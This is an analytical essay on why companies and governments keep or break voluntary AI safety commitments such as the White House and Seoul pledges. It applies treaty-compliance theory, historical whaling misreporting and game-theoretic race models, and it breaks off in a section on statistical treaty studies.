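# What makes states and companies comply with AI safety commitments

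## What has been promised, and what counts as keeping a promise

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to limit the harm that artificial intelligence might do. They range from testing a model before release to abandoning it if it proves too dangerous. Most date from July 2023 or later, and most carry no penalty for breaking them. The companies are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether these promises change behaviour is disputed, much as scholars of international law have long disputed whether treaties do. The answer depends on what companies and governments promised and what counts as keeping those promises.

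### Pledges by companies to governments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

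The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised:

1. to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find out what harm they could do;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
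4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images;
6. to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. Some use firm verbs, but others use looser ones that make it hard to tell when a company has stopped "investing in" security or "prioritising" research.

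Even the scope of the July commitments is open to argument. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then is in scope. If it means the day of release, a company that stays behind the leader could keep releasing models without owing a public report on any of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the standard for the September signatories to each company's own most advanced model.

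*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, identifies a larger gap, which is that the commitments don't explicitly tie the results of red-teaming to the decision to release. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still have kept the first commitment as written.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further on this point. The British and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine of the companies, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed the White House commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute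 from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Three of the eight clauses matter most. They are quoted here from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under clause II, a company sets "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under clause IV, the most strongly worded in either pledge, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risks under those thresholds. Under clause VII, it promises to be open with the public about all of this, but it may withhold details that would increase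 the risks or reveal "sensitive commercial information", if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit for society.

So the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its own mitigations are good enough. A closing note reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," without specifying who should be able to do this.

Companies have continued to make such pledges. In February 2026, Indian and global firms endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as two voluntary commitments.

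### Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it at set times, and specifies the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. Anthropic's framework of May 2025, for example, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models past that threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Many frameworks also require the company to halt if the safeguards are not ready.

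Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All twelve had also signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks can fairly be compared with clause IV. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Six had both, and Cohere's had neither. Several companies therefore published the document they had promised but left out some of what made the promise strong.

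A company can also rewrite its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company publicly explains its reasons. But if a company loosens a rule and then does something that only the new rule allows, it has complied with its current policy and departed from the earlier one. A claim that it "followed its framework" therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

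### Declarations between governments

Governments have mostly made their promises to one another at summits. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm our common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue". A day later, ministers from 27 nations went a little further and agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Eighty-nine countries and the EU have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). It is hard to think of an act that would violate an affirmation of dedication, which may help explain why so many governments can sign.

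Some of the companies' promises now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the EU's AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models. The White House and Seoul pledges and the summit declarations remain voluntary.

### What an outsider could check

The promises differ a good deal in how much of the relevant conduct anyone outside the company can observe.

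| Promise | What an outsider can see | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | The document and its date | Whether staff follow it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul, clause II) | Whether the framework contains any, and how precise they are | How close a given model has come |
| Do not develop or deploy above the threshold (Seoul, clause IV) | That a release took place | The risk assessment behind it, and any model still in development |
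| Red-team models (White House, 1) | Published results | The thoroughness of the tests, and findings held back |
| Protect unreleased weights (White House, 3) | Very little, unless a theft becomes public | Access lists and the programme against insider threats |
| Reward reports of flaws (White House, 4) | The terms of the bounty scheme | How the company handles the reports |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images (White House, 5) | The output itself, given a detection tool | Little |

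Outsiders can check whether a document or a feature exists. They have much more trouble checking promises about restraint and security, which matter most if a model is dangerous.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule or promise requires, whatever the reason. The idea comes from the political scientist Oran Young. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) quotes his definition, that compliance occurs when "actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior". A company that would have tested its model anyway complies as fully as one that tested it only because it had promised to.

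Effectiveness is the degree to which a rule reduces the problem that prompted it. A party can obey a badly designed rule perfectly and achieve nothing. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), one of the founding articles in this field, gives the standard example in a footnote. The members of the international whaling convention "complied fully with the quotas" that its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

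That example is right that the quotas were too high, but wrong that the whalers obeyed them. From 1948 the Soviet Union ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling whose scale became public only after the Cold War. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed it from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the commission. In the Antarctic the fleets reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721, and the humpback population there collapsed. The false figures also distorted the commission's rules. The Soviets reported large catches of undersized female sperm whales as males, so the commission lowered the minimum legal length to draw hunters away from the males, when the fleets had actually depleted the females.

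The distinction between compliance and effectiveness still holds after the correction, because lawful whaling under those quotas was also depleting many stocks. But decades after a major violation began, two careful lawyers mistook it for full compliance because the violators had supplied the data.

Depth, the third term, is how far a promise requires its maker to depart from what it would have done anyway. The definition follows Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Nobody can observe what a party would have done without its promise, so any estimate of depth is crude. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or a projection of the trend up to then as the baseline.

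On that measure, the same sentence can be deeper for one signatory than for another. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks when they promised at Seoul to publish one, so this part of the pledge required almost no new work from them, but it meant new work for a company without one. Clause IV has almost no depth as long as no model comes near a threshold. It could become very deep when one does, because the company would then have to give up a product while its competitors went on selling theirs. Years of easy compliance before then are weak evidence of what the company would do at that point.

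### Why compliance is hard to measure

Someone must decide how much compliance is enough before calling a party compliant. Simmons notes that agreements often allow several readings and that behaviour is often deliberately ambiguous. It is also unclear what to count. Chayes and Chayes ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They conclude that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with international agreements, and that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level, given the interests it protects. This standard seems reasonable for watermarks, since a few unmarked images do little harm, but it suits clause IV poorly because a single release could cause the harm the clause is meant to prevent.

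Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty in grading the White House signatories, because the commitments contain no criteria for deciding whether a company has kept them. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. This makes the grading far more orderly, but it still requires judgement, for example about how much power a company must give its trust and safety teams before it "empowers" them.

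Their method also measures disclosure more directly than conduct, as they acknowledge. A company could score zero because it did nothing or because it did the work without disclosing it, and by their reading only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish the evidence. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights, which are their most valuable property, so secrecy probably accounts for a good part of the low average score of 17% in that area. Scores could also be too high, since the graders relied on companies' accounts of themselves and left out leaks and press reports.

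The whaling commission depended on self-reporting in much the same way until 1972, when international observers began to board the factory ships. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, used the secret Soviet records to test what Japanese fleets had reported from the North Pacific. The Japanese fleets reported almost perfect compliance in 1968 and 1969, recording 97.3% of the female sperm whales they killed as being of legal length. The true Soviet figure for the same ocean and years was 6.6%. After the observers arrived, the number of large females in the Japanese reports fell sharply. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that the earlier lengths were systematically fabricated.

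Even when a failure is undisputed, its cause may be unclear. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories that had still published no framework around the end of 2025, well after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some may have lacked the staff to write one, or not known what would qualify. Others may have seen nothing to gain from publishing and nothing to lose by staying silent. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the missing document alone. Clearer wording and technical help would fix only the first problem, while inspection and penalties are aimed at the second. We therefore need evidence on whether parties break promises because they cannot keep them or because they would rather not.

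## Two explanations of noncompliance: inability and incentive

In the 1990s, treaty scholars disagreed about why governments break their commitments. According to the managerial account, governments usually mean to keep their promises and mostly fail because the wording is vague, they lack the means, or circumstances change. The remedy is clarification, help and dialogue. According to the enforcement account, governments break demanding promises because they benefit from doing so, and will keep them only if someone can detect and penalize violations. Much of the reasoning on both sides also applies to companies, but some of it fits them poorly.

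### Reasons to expect compliance

Chayes and Chayes, who hold the managerial account, assume that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They adopt this assumption because they find it useful for designing better treaties, and they argue that efficiency, interests and norms make it plausible.

The efficiency argument is that decisions take work, and no government can keep reassessing whether each of its obligations is worthwhile. Once a treaty is in force, officials therefore follow it by default, and anyone in the bureaucracy who wants to break it openly "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

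The argument from interests is that no state has to sign a treaty that doesn't suit it. Negotiations can last for years (those on the law of the sea took more than ten), and many agencies at home have to approve the national position. Governments partly discover what they want during this process. The final text should therefore suit the parties reasonably well. If violations are widespread, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain was bad.

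As for norms, they think states feel obliged to obey treaties much as people feel obliged to obey the law. Their best evidence is how carefully states negotiate, since foreign ministries would be unlikely to spend years on the wording of a text they expected everyone to ignore.

The efficiency argument applies well to AI companies. If a company employs people to test each model before release, skipping the tests takes a decision that somebody has to defend to colleagues. The argument from interests is weaker, because many companies had little part in writing the texts they signed. The later signatories of the White House commitments, for example, accepted a text that others had largely settled. The argument from norms also loses some force, since most AI pledges, unlike treaties, aren't legally binding.

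### Why willing parties still fail

Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent violations to ambiguity, limited capacity or the time that change takes.

Some ambiguity is unavoidable because drafters can't foresee every case. They also sometimes hide a disagreement behind a phrase that each side can interpret differently. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, forbade import quotas, for example. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". It is unclear whether this arrangement broke the rule.

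Another of their examples closely resembles the position of AI companies. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review every proposed test against detailed internal rules, which Chayes and Chayes believe it applied conscientiously. But the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. Likewise, when a company checks its models against unpublished criteria, outsiders have little reason to be reassured, even if the company is honest.

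Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not conducting them. A treaty on sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, scientists and money. Even rich states fall short, as when suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme although both countries had the will and the means to control such exports.

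On this view, AI companies have the best excuse when they fail at something technically difficult, such as protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service. Withholding a dangerous model takes no special skill, although finding out whether it is dangerous may require some.

Regulatory treaties often require changes that take years, so a party that is on its way to compliance can look like a violator at a given moment. Many treaties also begin with weak obligations and tighten them later. Chayes and Chayes defend this practice against activists who complain that it produces obligations only as strong as the least willing party will accept.

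They do accept that some violations are deliberate, as when a government signs a human rights treaty to please an audience, with little intention of carrying it out, but they think such cases are rare. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases of inconvenient commitments that raised a serious question of whether to comply. But the number may be small because the United States seldom made promises that were likely to become inconvenient.

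### Tolerance and persuasion

This is why Chayes and Chayes ask only for an "acceptable" level of compliance. They compare treaties to speed limits. Drivers on American interstates average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. The aim is to keep violations within bounds that the parties settle politically, as they settled the original rule.

For the same reason, Chayes and Chayes think that scholars have overestimated free riding. If a group of states is better off with a treaty, those states will keep complying even if others cheat. They concede that a regime could collapse once there are enough violations, or after a flagrant breach by a major party.

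AI restraint may work only if nearly every frontier developer takes part. If one developer withholds a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor releases a similar one, the public gets little protection and the cautious developer loses sales.

Chayes and Chayes call military and economic sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They would rather settle disputes about what the rules mean, give money and technical help to parties that need it, and make everyone's conduct visible. They combine these measures in what they call jawboning, in which the other parties ask a suspected violator to explain itself, then answer each excuse by clarifying the rule or supplying the missing help. A party acting in good faith will eventually comply, while one acting in bad faith will run out of excuses and must choose between obeying the rule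 and openly defying it, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

The two explanations overlap when a party complies to avoid public embarrassment. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), counts as punishment anything that lowers the net benefit of a violation, including a withheld loan or exclusion from another agreement. By that standard, public embarrassment is a mild sanction. The remaining disagreement is about how often a party is tempted to cheat and whether embarrassment is enough to stop it.

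### The selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply and rarely punish each other, but they dispute the conclusion that punishment is therefore unnecessary. They explain why with a story about school orchestras.

A school board member has supported cuts to music education, and a music teacher warns that the orchestras will get worse. To check, the board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals make no difference.

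But orchestras choose what they play, and one that hardly rehearses can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler. A listener can't learn much from the number of mistakes without considering how difficult the music is.

States choose their treaties in much the same way. They seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break continually, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep. Because of this selection problem, a high rate of compliance might mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or that they avoid making hard ones. Only the first would be a reason to expect states to keep a hard promise.

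The same problem affects comparisons between AI companies. A company that promises only to publish a document can have a perfect record, while one that promises to halt development under stated conditions may eventually break its promise. Ranking companies by the share of promises they keep rewards the first company for making an easier promise and gives every company a reason to do the same.

The rarity of punishment is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean either that sanctions are unnecessary or that the threat of them works. Downs points out that a successful deterrent is seldom used. Parties might also settle most disputes informally to avoid the consequences of a formal procedure, just as defendants accept plea bargains to avoid a trial.

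Downs and colleagues therefore suggest looking at what happens as an agreement becomes more demanding. One of their main examples is world trade. Under the GATT, either side in a dispute could block a panel's ruling. When governments agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where members can block a ruling only by unanimous agreement, and retaliation follows almost automatically if the offender won't change course or pay compensation. On the enforcement account, governments wanted stronger penalties because they had more to lose from cheating. Downs concedes that governments may have been wrong to think they needed those penalties.

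### How much punishment a promise needs

The theory behind this is a model of two states that set tariffs on each other's goods. Each gains by protecting its own industries with high tariffs, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both set low tariffs than if both set high ones. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated, the threat of future retaliation can keep both states cooperating.

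In the model, each state would charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. The states have a discount factor of 0.95, meaning they value a payoff in the next period at 0.95 times the same payoff now. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a certain number of periods.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then requires a threat of two periods of punishment. Larger cuts require longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even if any violation ended the treaty forever, the states could not sustain a cut larger than 37.19%.

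Behind these figures is a simple condition. A punishment deters if the one-period gain from cheating is no larger than the total loss from the punishment that follows, with later losses discounted. Suppose that a party gets K in each period while everyone keeps the promise, B in the period when it alone breaks it, and C in each period after the agreement has collapsed. With a discount factor of δ and a punishment lasting n periods, the promise holds if

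B − K ≤ (K − C) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Downs and colleagues stress that the penalty has to match what the violator gained, regardless of fairness. That gain may be much more or much less than what the victim lost.

In a hypothetical example, two AI companies could make a shallow pledge to run a short set of safety tests before each release, or a deep pledge to delay any model that fails a demanding set. Both companies benefit more from the deep pledge if they keep it, but a company also gains more from breaking it while its rival waits than from breaking the shallow one. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that each company values a gain one period from now at 90% of the same gain today.

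| | Shallow pledge | Deep pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per period if both keep it | 10 | 12 |
| Payoff from breaking it while the rival keeps it | 16 | 24 |
| Payoff per period after it collapses | 6 | 6 |
| One-period gain from breaking it | 6 | 12 |
| Loss in each period of punishment, before discounting | 4 | 6 |
| Periods of punishment needed if the rival detects every violation | 2 | 3 |
| Periods needed if it detects half of them | 4 | 6 |

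Under the shallow pledge, the violator loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 in one period of punishment, which is less than the 6 it gained. A second period adds 3.24 and brings the total loss to 6.84, which exceeds the gain. Under the deep pledge, the violator loses 10.26 over two periods but gains 12, so the rival has to threaten a third period, which raises the loss to 14.63. If the rival catches only half of all violations, the violator's expected loss halves, and the punishment must last four periods for the shallow pledge and six for the deep one.

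Longer punishments can make up for poor detection only to a point. Even under endless punishment, a violator of the deep pledge loses just 54 in discounted terms, so if the chance of detection is below about 22%, no length of punishment will deter a violation. This limit matters for promises about internal security or unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly observe.

Impatience has a similar effect. If the discount factor falls to 0.6, endless punishment is only just enough to sustain the shallow pledge and can't sustain the deep one. A company might care that little about later periods if it expected the race to be nearly over by then. So a promise could hold for years and fail near the end of the race, even if the company's values and the promise's wording stayed the same.

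Real punishments raise further problems, several of which Downs describes. Observers make mistakes, and if each side retaliates at the first suspicious sign, a false alarm can lead to repeated retaliation. It is safer to require strong evidence and then punish harder. Violators share the benefits of safety, as they do those of clean air, so the other parties may have to punish them by taking away something unrelated, such as access to a market. As membership grows, each member has less reason to take on the burden of punishing violators.

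Governments may also want the penalties to be weak. Downs suggests that the GATT's penalties were deliberately low. Politicians wanted free trade most of the time but knew they might need to protect an industry in a bad recession, and they didn't want a heavy penalty for doing so. AI companies that write their own rules have the same motive to keep the penalties for breaking them low.

### When inability is partly a choice

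Downs argues that violations due to inability and those due to incentive overlap, because parties partly choose how vague their promises are and how capable they are of keeping them. That would make it harder to sort violations by cause and apply the right remedy to each.

Negotiators who can't agree on a precise rule may adopt a vague one so they can announce a success. A party that later wants to break the rule can cite its vagueness. Parties should be glad to clear up accidental vagueness once someone notices it, and they should usually manage it quickly. But if they chose a vague rule because they disagreed, another meeting will probably bring back the same disagreement.

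The thresholds in the Seoul commitments offer a test. A company that only lacked a definition of intolerable risk should welcome a common one.

Incapacity can also be a choice. An official who could enforce a rule may find it easier not to, and a minister may not want to know whether the rule is being broken. Downs observes that politicians and business executives often find more capacity for oversight after a scandal. A large developer that says it lacks the staff to evaluate its models may be telling the truth, but it decided how many people to hire.

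Help can then weaken the incentive to comply, because parties that receive money and advice after every failure learn that failing does them little harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different side effect in a model of competing AI developers. When audits make safety research more productive, the developers race faster because the risk has fallen, which offsets 26–34% of the safety gain. Help can still be useful despite these effects, and some statistical work on treaties suggests that help and penalties work best together.

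Observers can also make the opposite mistake and take an accident for cheating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a company could invest too little in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences. If an agreement is unclear, competitors may not be able to tell whether the company has defected.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

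None of this shows how strongly AI developers are tempted not to comply. Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem. Companies might all prefer that everyone be careful, but care takes time, and each may fear losing its position to a less careful rival.

They reduce a company's choice to five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. Being careful pays if

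*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, therefore helps. For example, liability for accidents lowers the reward for carelessness, and inspections can raise each side's confidence in the other.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, so each side does better by being careless, even if it fully trusts its rival to be careful. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, *a* is larger than *c*, so each side prefers restraint unless the other races. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition can turn the first game into something like the second, since a company that expects retaliation has less to gain by exploiting a careful rival. They add that very rapid progress would make cooperation harder by making AI development more like a game played once.

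*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would be a trust dilemma from the start. It accepts the usual argument for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if so, the trailing state has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A state could therefore be worse off winning the race than if neither had raced.

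In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, contradicting their description of the game.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably need little enforcement.

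That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers, especially on how much worse it is to be left behind than to take part in the race. Suppose a state gets 9 by racing alone and −20 if it alone holds back. This is still a trust dilemma, since mutual restraint at 10 remains the best outcome. But each state now needs to be about 95% sure that the other will hold back before restraint makes sense, so verification would have to be excellent. The assumption of a decisive military advantage seems to support numbers like these, because the loser would be at the winner's mercy. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race between two states would end almost as badly for both as being left behind, which would lower the required confidence again.

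Other writers build the temptation to race into their models' payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, so it unsurprisingly favors racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing isn't in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

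The level of danger can determine whether the players face a dilemma at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play earns more in every round, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones as long as nothing goes wrong. At low risk, then, both players prefer to race and there is no dilemma. Once the maximum risk of losing everything passes about 13%, mutual safety becomes the better result overall, but unsafe play remains tempting in each round. Rivals who disagree about the size of the risk may therefore disagree about whether they have anything to gain from an agreement.

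A sound agreement may become unsustainable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. The pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats could reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause is sustainable until month 18.9. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

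### Conditional commitments

A party that mainly fears being the only one to show restraint can make a conditional commitment, which binds it only if others accept or keep a comparable one. For example, a company might promise to withhold models above some level of danger for as long as every competitor with a similar model does the same. The company then risks little by signing, even if the others refuse.

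This works best in a trust dilemma, where a party that is sure of its rival's restraint has no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, that party still wants to cheat, because breaking its promise becomes more profitable once the rival has stopped. There must therefore still be a penalty for breaking the promise.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises of this kind. In its simulations, a hundred players meet in pairs and race for a large prize. A player can be safe, which reduces its payoff in every round, or unsafe, which in the main example makes it one and a half times as fast. An unsafe player also risks causing a disaster and losing everything it has gained. Over time, players copy the strategies that have done well.

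With that speed advantage, players choose safety without any rule if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. If it is below about 33%, they race, and they earn more in total by racing. Between these levels, they would earn more if they all chose safety, but they tend to race anyway.

Han and colleagues then let each pair make a safety pledge that takes effect before the race only if both agree. If a player breaks the pledge, its partner or an outside institution can slow that player down. A player that declines to sign faces no penalty. In the riskier part of the middle range, players that are safe without any pledge do best. In the less risky part, the most successful strategy is to offer the pledge, keep it if the other player signs, punish a partner that cheats, and race against anyone who refuses. A player that refuses therefore doesn't get to race against a slower opponent.

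The result depends on effective punishment. When punishing a cheater slows the punisher just as much, some players sign the pledge and race anyway. The model therefore supports voluntary pledges with substantial penalties for breaking them. The Seoul commitments are voluntary but lack such penalties.

Han and colleagues also use the model to argue against punishing all unsafe play, because this would discourage racing where racing is better for the group. But the group includes only the racers, not bystanders, so a race with a 30% chance of disaster can count as desirable in the model. This may be reasonable if a failure only bankrupts a company, but not if it could start a pandemic.

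A conditional promise also needs someone to establish whether the condition holds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal for a "mutual auditor" that would test every participating developer's models for dangerous capabilities. Each developer would agree to pause certain work if its own model or a competitor's failed. This would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping, because the others would stop too. Competition law is an obstacle, since the arrangement could look like an agreement between rivals to restrict output. Independent auditors and objective tests would give the companies a better defence, and a pause required by law would not violate competition law.

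Companies can also make conditional promises on their own. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 statement that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so it could easily decide that the condition had not been met.

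These promises are easy to sign because each company is bound only if all the others show restraint, but that condition also makes them easy to leave. If sixteen companies sign such an agreement, a single violation, or a false report of one, releases the other fifteen. A more robust version would tolerate small lapses, or would let the others respond in proportion without abandoning the whole agreement.

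### What the models cannot settle

None of these models can establish which game real companies and governments are playing. The payoffs are assumptions, and precise results such as month 18.9 or 37.19% follow from them. Downs says game theory can't predict how common prisoner's dilemmas are compared with games in which nobody gains by cheating.

The models also treat a company or a state as a single calculating player. Chayes and Chayes object to this assumption for governments, whose officials argue over obligations, and it is doubtful for AI companies too. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Staff who care about safety might get a company to keep a promise that the models predict it would break, or they might be overruled when the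 stakes are highest.

A model can show only that certain assumptions lead to a certain result. Whether those assumptions hold depends on how states and companies behave, and the two explanations predict different behavior.

| | Managerial account | Enforcement account |
|---|---|---|
| Who fails? | Parties short of money, staff or expertise | Parties that gain most from breaking the promise, including rich and capable ones |
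| On which promises? | Vague or technically difficult ones | Deep ones, even if they are clear, and ones that others can't check |
| When? | Early on, or after an unexpected change, with improvement over time | When keeping the promise becomes expensive, or when detection or punishment weakens |
| Openly or not? | Mostly openly, with an explanation or a request for time or help | Secretly where possible, and otherwise behind an excuse |
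| What cures it? | Clearer rules, technical help, money and dialogue | Monitoring and penalties large enough to cancel the gain |

Some observations distinguish the two explanations better than others. Inability is a poor explanation when a wealthy company misses a clear deadline that was inexpensive to meet. If a party starts complying as soon as it receives training, and the penalties haven't changed, incentive probably doesn't explain its earlier noncompliance. Concealment is strong evidence of intent, because a party that misunderstood a rule has no reason to hide what it did. For example, several powers hid the true size of warships that exceeded the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s.

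The timing of a broken commitment is harder to interpret, because a competitor's release of a powerful model both changes a company's circumstances and increases its incentive to break a promise. Anthropic has cited its rivals' conduct to justify changing its own commitments, and that justification is consistent with either explanation. It would be more informative to know whether a company restored the old rule once its rivals had accepted the same one.

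## Statistical comparisons of treaties

Governments have signed enough treaties for researchers to compare how well different kinds have worked. If enforcement matters most, states should comply more with treaties that carry penalties. If most violations happen because states are unable to comply, the states with the weakest administrations should violate treaties most. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept.

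### Pooled evidence on treaty effects

The largest comparison is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

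Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress toward their goals. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not, although some may lack good studies. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Countries that joined it had worse human rights practices afterwards, no better health and more child labour.

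These are findings about effectiveness, so they bear on compliance only indirectly.

The studies measured outcomes as different as emissions, torture and trade. To combine the results, Hoffman and colleagues divided each estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. By convention, a Z-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant.

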